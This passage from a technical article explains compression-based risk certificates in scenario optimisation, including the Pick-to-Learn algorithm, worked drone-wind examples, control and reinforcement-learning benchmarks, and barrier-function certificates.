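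With such a limit, the designer can again choose N in advance. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) gives a bound for stable rules that never need more than d scenarios to reproduce a decision. The bound doesn't assume convexity or non-degeneracy. Dropping the non-degeneracy assumption helps in practice because nobody can check it when the distribution is unknown. For d = 5, N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Berger's bound is 2.7%, close to the 2.3% for convex problems. About 2,720 scenarios would bring it down to 1%.

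### How fast the bound approaches k/N

As N grows, the 2023 bound approaches k/N, the fraction of scenarios that either determine the decision or make it fail. The margin above k/N shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / N). For an event fixed in advance, estimating the probability from its frequency in N trials requires a margin of order 1/√N. The extra logarithm in the 2023 bound raised the question of whether using data to choose a decision makes its risk harder to estimate.

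Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, proved in October 2026 that it does not affect the rate. For any compression scheme with preference, the risk is at most

k/N + max{1/√N, 2 ln(1/δ)/√N}

with confidence 1 − δ. They also show that the term k/N is necessary: no valid bound based on k alone can go below it for any δ under one half.

This result comes from dividing δ differently. The 2023 bound assigns an equal share, δ/N, to each sample size m in the sum, while the 2026 proof assigns all of δ to a single size, m = N − √N, rounded to a whole number. This choice is close to the best one for every k at once when N is extremely large, but it gives loose bounds at ordinary sample sizes. With N = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula used in the proof gives a bound of 36%. Even with a million scenarios and k = 5,000, it gives 1.9%, while the 2023 formula gives 0.54%. The new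 theorem establishes how fast risk estimates can improve, but the 2023 formula is still the better choice for certificates.

| Bound for N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶ | What it assumes | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convex theorem of 2008 | Convex problem with d = 5 | 2.3% |
| Berger (2025) | Stable rule, k never above 5 | 2.7% |
| Campi and Garatti (2023) | Preference, observed k = 5 | 2.9% |
| Campi and colleagues (2018) | Any rule that satisfies all scenarios, observed k = 5 | 4.9% |
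| Garatti and Campi (2026) | Preference, observed k = 5 | 36% |

The share of scenarios on which the decision fails can be a much poorer guide to the risk than k/N. Garatti and Campi illustrate this with the smallest convex region that contains N random points in a plane. A new point outside the region counts as a violation. No sampled point lies outside, so the observed failure rate is always zero. The corners determine the region, so k is the number of corners. If the points are spread evenly over a disk, k grows only like the cube root of N, and the risk soon becomes small. If they all lie on a circle, every point is a corner, so k = N, and a new point on the circle falls outside the region with probability one.

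### What one certificate says about the risk

Suppose a designer finds k = 5 and reports that the risk is at most 4.9%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. This confidence is an average over every value of k that might have come up, so the theorem does not guarantee that the claim is false for at most one in a million of the datasets with k = 5.

Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, prove that without further information no useful claim can be made about the risk given the observed k. Their counterexample is a convex problem in two variables, which is to find the lowest point above a set of curves, each of which is V-shaped or U-shaped. The tips of the V-shaped curves are at random positions along a horizontal line, and the U-shaped curves all lie lower. If the sample contains two or more V-shaped curves, two of them determine the solution. So k can be 1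 only if the sample contains at most one, and then the solution violates every other V-shaped curve that might turn up.

If 99% of curves are V-shaped, then whenever k = 1 the risk is at least 99%. With 1,000 scenarios and δ = 10⁻⁶, the 2018 formula would bound the risk at 2.7%, so every certificate issued with k = 1 would be false. The theorem still holds, because the probability of drawing 999 or more U-shaped curves is about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁵. A low k and a high risk can occur together only rarely, but if a low k is itself rare, it may indicate an unrepresentative sample rather than a safe decision.

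The missing quantity is the probability p of observing this particular k. At most a fraction δ of all datasets lead to a false certificate, so at most a fraction δ/p of the datasets with this k do. In the control problem with eight inputs, k was 5 in about 35% of simulated samples of 1,000 scenarios and 3 in about 5%. If these frequencies are accurate, at most about three in a million certificates with k = 5 would be false, and at most about twenty in a million with k = 3. A designer with only one dataset and no simulator can't estimate p this way. But Garatti and Campi show that a prior belief about how k is distributed is enough to draw strong conclusions about the risk given k, and that people with different priors reach similar conclusions.

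A designer without such a prior can still choose a very small δ. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the 2018 bound for k = 5 from 4.9% to 5.8%. With the smaller δ, at most one in a million certificates with the observed k would be false, even if that k occurred in only one dataset in 10,000.

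## How can any training algorithm be given a certificate?

Ordinary training makes a neural network depend on every scenario in the dataset, which leaves it without a useful certificate. Pick-to-Learn (P2L), introduced by Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023) in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, avoids this by putting a loop around the training algorithm that passes it only the scenarios the current policy handles worst. If the policy soon handles every scenario outside its training list, most of the dataset never enters training, and the short list is enough to rebuild the policy. Until recently there was no compression scheme for deep neural networks, according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025).

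### The loop, line by line

The designer supplies a dataset D of N scenarios, a training algorithm L, an initial policy h₀, a requirement that a policy either meets or fails in each scenario, and a ranking of the scenarios from worst handled to best. For the drone, the requirement is f(θ, w) ≤ 0, and f can also provide the ranking, so that the wind that brings the drone closest to a wall ranks worst. The loop has five steps:

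1. Start with an empty training list T and set the policy h to h₀.
2. Test h on every scenario outside T. If h meets the requirement in all of them, stop and return h and T.
3. Otherwise, find the scenario outside T that h handles worst.
4. Add that scenario to T.
5. Run L on T to get a new h, and go back to step 2.

The loop always ends, because T grows by one scenario each time. At worst it takes in the whole dataset.

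As a small example, suppose the policy has one setting θ, the crosswind for which the drone is trimmed. A flight stays clear of the walls if its crosswind is within 4 metres per second of θ. The training algorithm sets θ to the average of the winds in T. The designer has ten recorded winds, of 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 metres per second, and starts from θ = 0.

| Winds in T | θ | Winds outside T that cause a failure | Next wind added |
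|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 12, 1 | 6.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 12, 1, 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, 1, 11, 3 | 6.75 | none | none: stop |

Averaging all ten winds gives 6.6, almost the same policy. But leaving out any one wind changes that average, so ordinary training has k = 10, compared with k = 4 for P2L. Even with k = 4, ten data points are too few for a useful certificate, because the bound at 95% confidence is about 80%.

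The final policy still fails in three winds from its training list, those of 1, 11 and 12 metres per second. The stopping test excludes them because k already includes every member of T. Garatti and Campi divide k into the scenarios on which the decision fails and an "excess" of scenarios that it handles but that are needed to rebuild it. Here the excess is one wind, of 3 metres per second. The bound on the risk is the observed failure rate, plus the excess divided by N, plus a margin for chance.

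### Why the training algorithm can be anything

The certificate relies on preference, and the loop has this property for any L. Suppose the designer adds an eleventh wind and reruns the loop. The two runs proceed identically until the new wind ranks worst, because the same T produces the same policy and the ranking of any two winds doesn't depend on which others are in the dataset. If the new wind never ranks worst, T comes out the same as before; otherwise the new wind enters T and stays there. The second run therefore cannot end with a subset of the original ten winds other than the first run's T. In the example, a new wind of 7.5 metres per second would leave T unchanged, while one of 14 would be the first to enter it.

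This argument assumes only that L always returns the same policy for the same list. L can therefore train a neural network by gradient descent with a fixed random seed, and the policy it returns can depend on the order of the list.

The selection step must pick the worst scenario under a ranking that depends only on T and the current policy. A loop that picked the second-worst scenario would lack the preference property, as does the scheme that keeps the second-highest gust. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that every preferent rule for picking one scenario at a time is equivalent to picking the top scenario in some ranking.

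The remaining step connects the compression to the risk. Suppose the final policy fails in a fresh wind, and we run the loop on T plus that wind. The loop adds the wind to T either along the way or at the end, if it is still causing a failure. So every fresh scenario that breaks the constraint changes the compression, and the risk is at most the probability of such a change. Campi and Garatti had already bounded that probability for every preferent compression.

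Some scenarios change the compression even though the final policy handles them. For example, the final policy handles a wind of 2.8 metres per second, which is within 4 of the final θ, 6.75. But when T held 12, 1 and 11 and θ was 8, this wind would have ranked worse than the wind of 3 and been added to T instead. The bound counts such winds as failures. Paccagnan and colleagues identify this as the only source of looseness in their result, since they can bound the probability of a change in the compression closely from both above and below.

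### The theorem and one value

In a 2025 paper on control problems, Paccagnan and colleagues state the theorem in its current form. With confidence 1 − δ, the risk of the policy that P2L returns is at most ε̄(k, δ, N), where k is the length of T. For k < N, this bound is the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(δ/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1,

and for k = N it is 1. This is the equation for preferent compression from the previous section, rearranged. The code that accompanies the paper solves it in a form that is easier to interpret. For N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, the equation becomes

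εN · P(exactly k heads) = δ · P(more than k heads).

For N = 1,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a policy that needed 100 scenarios, setting ε = 16.1% makes the expected number of heads 161 and the probability of exactly 100 heads about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying 161 by that probability gives about 10⁻⁶, which matches the right-hand side, so the risk is at most 16.1%. The 2018 bound for non-convex problems gives 31.7% for the same k and N, so the improvement in percentage points is much larger than it was for k = 5.

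The designer can also train h₀ on part of the dataset before the loop begins. A sensible initial policy makes the ranking more informative and usually shortens T, but the scenarios used for pretraining no longer count towards N.

### Stopping early

P2L runs until the policy has no failures outside T, which can take many rounds if a few scenarios are nearly impossible. P2L+, an extension from the same 2025 paper, can stop under a different rule. It then lists the set U of scenarios outside T on which the policy still fails, and the same theorem holds with k = |T| + |U|.

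Stopping early can improve the certificate. After two additions in the example, T contains 12 and 1, θ is 6.5, and only the wind of 11 still causes a failure. The two elements of T and the one failure give k = 2 + 1 = 3, compared with 4 at the end of the full run. With 95% confidence, the bound falls from about 80% to about 71%.

This lower bound holds only if the designer decided in advance to stop after two additions. To choose the stopping point afterwards, the designer can run the loop through all N scenarios, record the policy and k after each addition, and certify all the policies jointly with confidence 1 − Nδ. With 1,000 scenarios and δ = 10⁻⁹ for each policy, the joint confidence is 1 − 10⁻⁶, and the designer can then pick the policy with the lowest bound.

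P2L+ can also partly account for the severity of failures. The designer can set several limits, then count the failures and bound the risk at each one. With r limits, all the bounds hold together with confidence 1 − rδ. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) instead derives bounds for real-valued losses.

### Four control problems

Paccagnan and colleagues tested P2L on four kinds of control problem, each time against an established method.

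The first was reachability analysis, which estimates the states a system might reach. They simulated a driven nonlinear spring from 2,000 random initial states, recorded its position and speed at a later time, and drew a region meant to contain future outcomes. A violation is a new outcome outside the region, and a smaller region is more useful. P2L used 200 of the outcomes to draw an initial region and the other 1,800 in the loop. Over 20,000 repetitions, its average bound on the risk was 3.4% with 99% confidence, which corresponds to a T of about 36 outcomes.

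The rival methods were conformal prediction and a held-out test, which both set aside some of the data for certification. At comparable certified risks, a typical P2L region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for each rival. P2L's regions also missed fewer new outcomes than either rival's. The setup favored the rivals, because each was allowed the best of nine data splits without reducing δ to correct for that choice.

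In the second problem, a controller with two adjustable numbers had to keep a simple linear system's cost below a fixed limit. With 128 recorded disturbance histories, P2L's bound on the probability of exceeding the limit averaged 29.4%, and the measured probability was 16.4%. A PAC-Bayes method, which certifies a random choice among policies, did worse on both measures, with an average bound of 35.3% and a measured probability of 17.9%. P2L's bound was still nearly twice the measured probability. P2L also certified a neural-network policy that steers two robots through a narrow opening. The earlier PAC-Bayes study of this task gave no risk bounds.

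The third problem was to fly a drone to a target through gusts without entering forbidden zones. The usual method divides the drone's possible states into cells, estimates a range for the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, and plans for the worst case within those ranges. Its guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true probabilities, so the ranges have to be wide, which makes the plans cautious and the guarantees weak. P2L used the same planner for its L, but with much narrower ranges, because its certificate does not depend on them.

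With 50 recorded gust histories, P2L guaranteed a success probability of just over 64% on average, compared with 38% for the usual method. An operator is unlikely to accept a guarantee that allows about one flight in three to fail, but 50 histories are too few to support a strong guarantee. Even with an empty T, the bound on the risk would have been about 13%. The comparison also shows that a designer can use a doubtful model to find a policy without weakening the certificate. The planner assumed that gusts at different moments are independent, but P2L's certificate would remain valid if they were not.

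The fourth problem was to find one controller that limits the effect of random disturbances on 10,000 sampled versions of an uncertain system. A standard approach makes this convex by requiring a single stability proof to cover every version, which rules out some good controllers. Paccagnan and colleagues instead used a non-convex solver, with a separate proof for each version in T. They tried both methods on two systems, one of them a helicopter, and gradually increased the uncertainty. The convex method performed worse and eventually found no controller, while P2L continued to find good ones. P2L's certificate bounds the probability that a new version of the system responds more strongly to disturbances than the worst one in T.

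### A spacecraft landing

*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to the powered descent of a spacecraft in an uncertain gravitational field. Covariance steering designs a controller that keeps both the average path and the spread of paths around it within limits. It does this by solving a convex problem, but only for a simplified model with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. A controller designed by covariance steering alone for a total risk of 5% violated the requirements in 9.6% of 1,000 fresh runs of a more detailed simulator.

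Kong and colleagues use covariance steering as the training algorithm in P2L. In each round, they run the current controller in the detailed simulator on a fixed set of random draws and add the draw with the most violations to T. The training step then tightens the limits in the simplified problem according to the violations in T, by moving the safety boundaries inwards, lowering the thrust limit or reducing the permitted spread at landing. They started with 100 draws and added 100 at a time until the bound fell below 5%. With 600 draws, the bound was 4.9%, with a stated confidence of 99.9%, and the controller failed in 3.1% of the same 1,000 fresh runs.

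The stated confidence of 99.9% is slightly too high, because stopping at the first bound below 5% is a choice made after seeing the data. Kong and colleagues treat the certificate at each sample size as self-contained, and would correct δ only if the designer chose the best of several bounds. The six certificates hold simultaneously with 99.4% confidence, which is the safer figure to report. Dividing δ by six to keep the confidence at 99.9% would have raised the final bound slightly above the 5% target.

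Kong and colleagues are stricter about tuning. They require the designer to fix how much each violation tightens the limits before drawing the scenarios for the certificate. If finding good values takes some experimenting, they use a separate batch of draws and don't count it in N.

### What the certificate costs

The most obvious drawback of P2L is that it trains repeatedly. The 2023 paper trained a neural network on 1,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. P2L took about two minutes on a laptop, compared with five seconds for training once and testing on held-out images. Paccagnan and colleagues reply that P2L is meant for settings where data are scarce and training can take place offline. They add that the early rounds are fast because T is still short, and that each round can start from the previous network instead of from scratch. This warm start doesn't affect the theorem,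 because the sequence of scenarios in T still determines the final network.

The designer can also add several scenarios per round. This is equivalent to adding them one at a time but retraining only after every few additions, so the theorem still holds. In the example with ten winds, adding two at a time puts 12 and 11 into T first, then 1 and 3, which gives the same T after two rounds of training instead of four. In other problems, adding scenarios in groups may lengthen T, because retraining on some members of a group would have made the others unnecessary.

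P2L also has to test each new policy on the same scenarios, which is easy in a simulator. Wind conditions can't be repeated exactly for a real drone, so the designer needs a record of the wind and a model that predicts how the drone would have flown in it under a different policy. The certificate then applies to the flights the model predicts and doesn't account for errors in the model.

The length of T depends on how the designer defines "worst". Suppose the loop with ten winds always added the weakest wind that causes a failure, instead of the one farthest from θ. It would add 5, 11, 1, 12 and 3, giving k = 5 rather than 4. Both certificates would be valid, but the one with k = 5 would be weaker. The drone experiment used an arbitrary ordering of this kind, and Paccagnan and colleagues say there is room for better rules. A designer who tries several rankings or training algorithms on the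 same data has to multiply δ by the number of attempts, which raises the bound only slightly.

P2L gives weak certificates to policies that need much of the data. If 500 of 1,000 scenarios end up in T, the bound is 59% for δ = 10⁻⁶, even if the policy handles all 1,000. The digit experiment shows a milder form of the problem. After pretraining on half of the images, P2L's network misclassified 7.2% of new images and had a bound of 14.3%, with 96.5% confidence. The held-out method had a tighter bound of 12.9%, but its network misclassified 7.9%. P2L's network was as accurate as one trained on all 1,000 images, which would leave no images for computing a held-out bound.

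Since Paccagnan and Tirlea proved the formula tight, a better certificate requires a shorter T, more scenarios or further assumptions. Retraining shortens T only if what the policy learns from one failure helps it in other scenarios. Kong and colleagues point out that if retraining never changes the policy, the loop collects every scenario on which h₀ fails, and the certificate is for h₀ itself.

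## What is certified when whole tasks or environments are sampled?

In the drone example, a scenario is the wind during one flight, so one flight shows whether the policy copes with it. A scenario can also be a whole environment with its own dynamics or goal, such as a new valley, a new warehouse or a robot of a different weight. The policy then runs many episodes in each environment, and its performance there is an average, such as the probability of reaching the target. A violation is an environment in which that average falls below a required level B. The certificate bounds the probability that the next environment, drawn from the same distribution, is one of these. (The next section covers scenarios much smaller than an episode, namely single states.)

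### Two layers of chance

Suppose an engineer tests a delivery drone in 250 valleys, with 1,000 flights in each, and all 250,000 flights succeed. If every flight were an independent scenario, the failure rate would be at most 0.0018% with 99% confidence. But flights in the same valley share its obstacles and typical weather. If the drone always crashes in 1.8% of valleys, the chance that none of these valleys is among the 250 is about 1%. More flights in the same valleys would not change that chance, so no distribution-free bound with 99% confidence can be below about 1.8%.

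The flights in each valley add a second source of uncertainty. The engineer observes only the share of flights that succeeded, not the drone's true success probability in that valley, so a few lucky flights can make the drone look acceptable in a valley where it fails too often.

Earlier work mostly dealt with the first layer alone. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for new environments drawn from the training distribution, but assumes that performance in each sampled environment is known exactly. Badings and colleagues' study of the drone crossing a valley also assumes full knowledge of every sampled environment. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) treats each environment as one data point and bounds the average cost over new environments, which doesn't show in how many of them the policy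 performs badly.

### Interval models of each environment

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) handles both layers together. It models each environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. These probabilities differ between environments. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and can run episodes in each sampled environment.

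Most of their tests used 600 sampled environments, half for training and half for verification. In each environment, they counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, and turned the proportions into intervals. The intervals are wide enough to contain all of that environment's true transition probabilities with confidence 1 − β, where β was 10⁻⁴.

They merge the intervals from all the training environments, keeping the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each transition. They then compute the policy that does best if every transition takes the worst value in its merged interval. They also try reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, aiming to do well in the worst training environment. The certificate is valid for either policy because it depends only on the verification environments.

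The policy stays fixed during verification. With probability at least 1 − β, its worst-case performance under an environment's intervals is a lower bound on its true performance in that environment. The certified performance level is the lowest of the 300 lower bounds.

If all 300 lower bounds were certain to be correct, this would be a scenario program with one variable, the promised level, which must not exceed any of the bounds. The formula for clean runs would give a risk of at most 1.5% with 99% confidence. But the probability that all 300 bounds are correct may be as low as 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, which is already too low for a 99% certificate.

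Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only K of the N lower bounds to be correct. They treat the remaining N − K scenarios as if the designer had dropped them, which lets them use Campi and Garatti's 2011 theorem. Allowing two errors among the 300 is enough, since the probability of three or more is about four in a million. This gives a bound of 2.7% with 99% confidence.

In the drone benchmark, the promised level was a 71% probability of reaching the target without a crash, and the certificate bounded the risk of falling below that level in a new environment at 2.7%. The policy fell below it in 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. Dropping the five worst verification environments raised the promised level, but also raised the bound to 5.2% and the observed risk to 2.3%. With ten dropped, the bound was 7.5% and the observed risk was 5.7%.

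A low risk bound doesn't make a policy useful. In a benchmark where a vehicle must keep in contact with its controller, the certificates for two policies had the same risk bound of 2.7%, but the certified success probability was 0.02% for the policy from reinforcement learning and 77.7% for the policy from the merged intervals.

The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on the model. The designer must divide β among all the unknown transitions, so the intervals widen as the model grows, and the drone benchmark has 86,912 transitions in total. The calculation also assumes that every transition is at its worst at the same time. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is pessimistic for a drone, since the wind may push it into an obstacle on the left or on the right but is unlikely to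 do both.

### A lower bound for each task

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do without the model. They call each sampled environment a task, and tasks may differ in their goals as well as their dynamics and may have continuous states. The method needs only the outcomes of episodes:

1. Fix the policy, the required performance B, and the error probabilities δ and β.
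2. Draw N tasks and run the policy m times in each.
3. For each task, compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's average performance, which is correct with probability at least 1 − β.
4. Count the tasks whose lower bound is below B. This number is k(B).
5. Solve an equation for ε, the bound on the probability that a new task has an average performance below B.

The equation is

Σ_{i=K}^{N−k(B)} C(N − k(B), i)(1 − β)ⁱ β^{N−k(B)−i} − (1 − δ/(N + 1)) = Σ_{i=0}^{N−K} C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^{N−i}.

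The first sum is the probability that at least K of the N − k(B) lower bounds that reach B are correct, if each is correct with probability exactly 1 − β. The sum on the right is the probability of at most N − K heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. So N − K stands in for the number of bad tasks in the sample, which includes the k(B) tasks whose lower bounds fell below B and an allowance for others that only appeared to reach B.

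A high K keeps this allowance small, but if K is too high, the left-hand side is negative and the equation has no solution. The computer tries every possible K and keeps the one with the lowest ε. Since K may depend on the data, the method splits the permitted error δ equally among the N + 1 possible values of K, so each gets δ/(N + 1). By contrast, the designer has to choose β before seeing the episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend setting β to about δ/N.

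In an example of the method, an agent has to take five steps along a row of cells. At each step it slips with probability p, which ends the episode, so its success probability is (1 − p)⁵. The slip probability defines the task. With p = 2%, the agent succeeds in 90.4% of episodes in the long run. Requiring a success probability of at least B = 80% means that p can be at most 4.4%. The test uses 250 tasks with 1,000 episodes each and a confidence level of 99%.

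Suppose that 904 of the 1,000 episodes succeed in the task with p = 2%. For success-or-failure outcomes, the method uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the success probability at which a result at least this good would have a probability of only β. With β = 10⁻⁴, the value used in the paper's main experiments, the bound is about 86.5%. This task counts as reaching B = 80%, but it would fall short of B = 90% even though its true success probability is slightly above 90%. A task with 1,000 successes has a lower bound of 99.1%, so 1,000 episodes per task cannot certify a higher B.

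If all 250 lower bounds reach B, then k(B) = 0 and the best K is 248. The probability of three or more incorrect bounds is about 2.5 in a million, well within the permitted share of 40 in a million. Solving the equation with N − K = 2 gives ε = 5.9%. If ten lower bounds fall short of B, ε rises to 12.4%.

Schnitzer and colleagues chose the distribution of p themselves, so they could calculate the true share of tasks with a success probability of at least B. They plotted both this share and the certified share, 1 − ε, against B. The certified curve stayed below the true one, and they describe it as tight.

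If B is fixed in advance, a simpler calculation gives a smaller upper bound on the risk. When a task's true performance is below B, its lower bound reaches B with probability at most β. So if a share r of all tasks has true performance below B, each sampled task adds one to k(B) with probability at least r(1 − β), and the ordinary binomial formula applies. The upper bound on the risk is then 1.8% instead of 5.9% for k(B) = 0, and 7.9% instead of 12.4% for k(B) = 10.

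The theorem is stated only for a fixed B, but the higher values are still useful. If the designer allows two incorrect lower bounds at every threshold, dividing δ by N + 1 is enough to make the whole curve simultaneously valid with 99% confidence. The designer can then look at the curve before deciding what performance to promise.

### Tests on simulated robots

The 2026 experiments cover one more grid and three robot simulations, all with δ = 1% and β = 10⁻⁴. In BridgeWorld, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, with a slip probability between 20% and 30% on the left and below 20% on the right. With 200 tasks and 1,000 episodes per task, the certificates correctly ranked the policy that always takes the right bridge as safer.

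Cheetah and Walker are simulated legged robots. Their mass and body size vary from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the standard values, and the policy receives both values as inputs. Performance is a score between 0 and 1,000, so the lower bound comes from an inequality that uses the variance of the scores. In Zones, a robot moves among coloured areas and each task is a new instruction, such as reaching a purple zone while avoiding green and yellow ones, then reaching a green zone while avoiding blue ones.

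To check the certificates, Schnitzer and colleagues estimated the true share of tasks at each level of B from 10⁷ further episodes in each of these settings. The certified curves, averaged over ten repetitions, stayed below these estimates everywhere and followed them closely. The largest certification set had 200 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, a fiftieth of the number of episodes used to check each setting.

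The number of tasks limits what the method can certify, however good the policy is. Even if every lower bound reaches B, the equation gives a risk of about 20% for 50 tasks, 12% for 100 and 7% for 200. Running more episodes per task raises the lower bounds towards the true averages, which can reduce k(B), but only more tasks can lower these minimum risks.

Schnitzer and colleagues also compared the new method with the 2024 one on BridgeWorld, using the same numbers of tasks and episodes. The new bounds were consistently tighter. On a larger grid, the 2024 bounds became much looser because the intervals had to cover many more transitions, while the new ones stayed about as close to the observed performance. The older method has an advantage for tasks that never end, because the new one requires a performance measure that cannot fall as an episode continues, such as whether the robot has ever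 reached its target.

All these tasks come from simulators. Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer to real robots for future work. The distribution of tasks may differ on real robots, and a later section discusses this transfer.

### Fresh tasks for the certificate

The 2026 method certifies an already trained policy. As with clean runs, the tasks used for the certificate must therefore not be used to train or tune the policy, and they can be used to select the best of several training runs only if δ is corrected.

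The 2024 method has the same requirement and meets it by splitting the environments into two sets. In both methods, scenario theory covers only the choice of a single number, the promised performance, and not the search through policies.

Rickard and colleagues instead use the same environments to choose the policy and to certify it. They assume that the transition probabilities of each sampled environment are known, optimise the policy for the worst of 200 environments, and compute a risk bound from the number of support constraints. In one version of the drone benchmark, the policy had a promised success probability of 19.5% and a risk bound of 24.5%, while the observed risk was 7.7%. The bound would have been 5.6%, at the same confidence, for a policy fixed in advance that met its promised level in all 200 environments. Reusing the environments therefore made the bound considerably looser,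 but avoided the need for a second set.

Their count of support constraints is also questionable. They count the environments in which the policy performs exactly at the promised level, and assume that no others affect the solution. That assumption can fail in non-convex problems, as in the tent example, and the search over policies is not generally convex. When they computed a policy from merged intervals instead, the risk bound was 15.5% for a toy model and 100% in every other benchmark. The bound is often this high because an environment counts if it sets the highest or lowest value for even one transition.

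Rickard and colleagues also tested the approach of Badings and colleagues, which plans separately for each environment. That approach gave a risk bound of 5.6%, but the bound concerns whether a good plan exists once the operator knows the conditions. When the drone used a plan made for one randomly drawn set of conditions under a different set, it fell short of the promised performance in 75% to 80% of cases.

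### The next task and the next episode

A guarantee about average performance in a new task differs from a guarantee about the next episode. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that moves to a new warehouse. Its owner may accept occasional slips if the robot's long-run output is high enough, so the relevant measure is its average performance in that warehouse. For a one-time medical decision, the relevant probability is the chance that the one episode fails, taken over both the draw of the task and the chance events within the episode.

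The task-level certificate implies a bound for the next episode, but often a weak one. If at least 94.1% of tasks have a success probability of 80% or more, the next episode in a new task succeeds with probability at least 0.941 × 0.8, or about 75%. A failure probability of 10% for the next episode does not determine how often the robot fails in any one warehouse, which matters a great deal to an owner who has only one. The robot could fail in 10% of episodes in every warehouse, or never fail in 90% of warehouses and always fail in the rest.

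Certifying the next episode is simple if the engineer runs one episode in each of N tasks, because each task-episode pair is then an independent scenario and the formula for clean runs applies. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that such guarantees use data poorly because they can use only one episode per task. Repeated episodes in the same task are not independent, so the standard formula would overstate the evidence they provide.

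Methods for grouped data show that this conclusion is too strong. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, study data such as several measurements on each patient. One of their methods randomly picks one observation from each group, and another repeats this many times and combines the results. They recommend the repeated version when a guarantee is needed.

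*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every observation directly. It extends conformal prediction, which uses past scores to set a limit that the next score will stay within with a chosen probability. For the drone, the score could be f, the amount by which a flight came too close to a wall. With 99 valleys, each valley gets a weight of 1%, shared equally among its flights, and the last 1% goes to an infinitely bad score that represents the unseen valley. The limit is the lowest value with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it. A flight in a new valley then stays within the limit with probability at least 95%.

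Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 groups of five observations and a target coverage of 80%. Their method covered 81.3% of new observations on average, compared with 80.5% for picking one observation per group. Its coverage also varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points instead of 6.

The 95% in the drone example is an average over all the datasets the engineer might have collected. It has no separate δ, so the probability for the limit the engineer actually computed may be below 95%. To get a bound with its own confidence level, the engineer can use the share of failed flights in each valley. These shares are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their expected value is the probability that the next flight in a new valley fails. The inequalities that Schnitzer and colleagues apply to scores within a task can therefore bound this probability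 using all the flights.

All these guarantees apply to a task in which the policy has not yet run. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also covers the case where a few observations from the new group are already available, such as after a robot's first episodes in a new warehouse. Its guarantee again holds on average over datasets.

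## What is certified when individual states are sampled?

A certificate function lets an engineer prove that a system is safe without simulating its behaviour. It assigns a number to every state, and the system is safe if a few conditions on that number hold at every state. There are usually infinitely many states, so an engineer may use the scenario approach to check the conditions at a random sample of them. But a condition that holds at 99.9% of states can still fail at some point in every run of the system, because every run may pass through the remaining 0.1%.

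### A barrier for the drone

The best-known certificate function for safety is the barrier function. Suppose the drone's state is just its sideways position x, in metres from the centre line of the corridor. The drone starts within 1 metre of the line, and its position is unsafe at 1.5 metres or more. In still air, the policy reduces the distance by a fifth at every time step, so x becomes 0.8x. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 then meets three conditions:

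- B is at most zero at every possible start.
- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
- B never rises from one step to the next.

Since B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, the drone never reaches an unsafe state. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) gives this theorem for systems controlled by neural networks. The conditions concern single states and single steps, but the proof covers flights of any length. A more realistic model would include the drone's speed in the state, and B would have to be higher when the drone is moving fast towards a wall.

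Finding a barrier by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to act as barriers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that such a network guarantees nothing by itself, because it only approximates a valid barrier. Researchers can check the network by dividing the state space into small cells and bounding the network's output over each cell, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

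### Fitting a certificate at sampled states

In the scenario approach, each randomly drawn state can serve as a scenario, with the parameters of B as the decision variables. A state violates the constraint if B fails any of the conditions there. The risk is the probability that a state drawn from the sampling distribution violates the constraint.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems with continuous random noise. Its B is never negative, is at most 1 at the starts and at least H at the unsafe states, and falls on average everywhere else outside the goal. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has a probability of at most 1/H of ever reaching H. The system therefore reaches its goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/H, which is 95% for H = 20.

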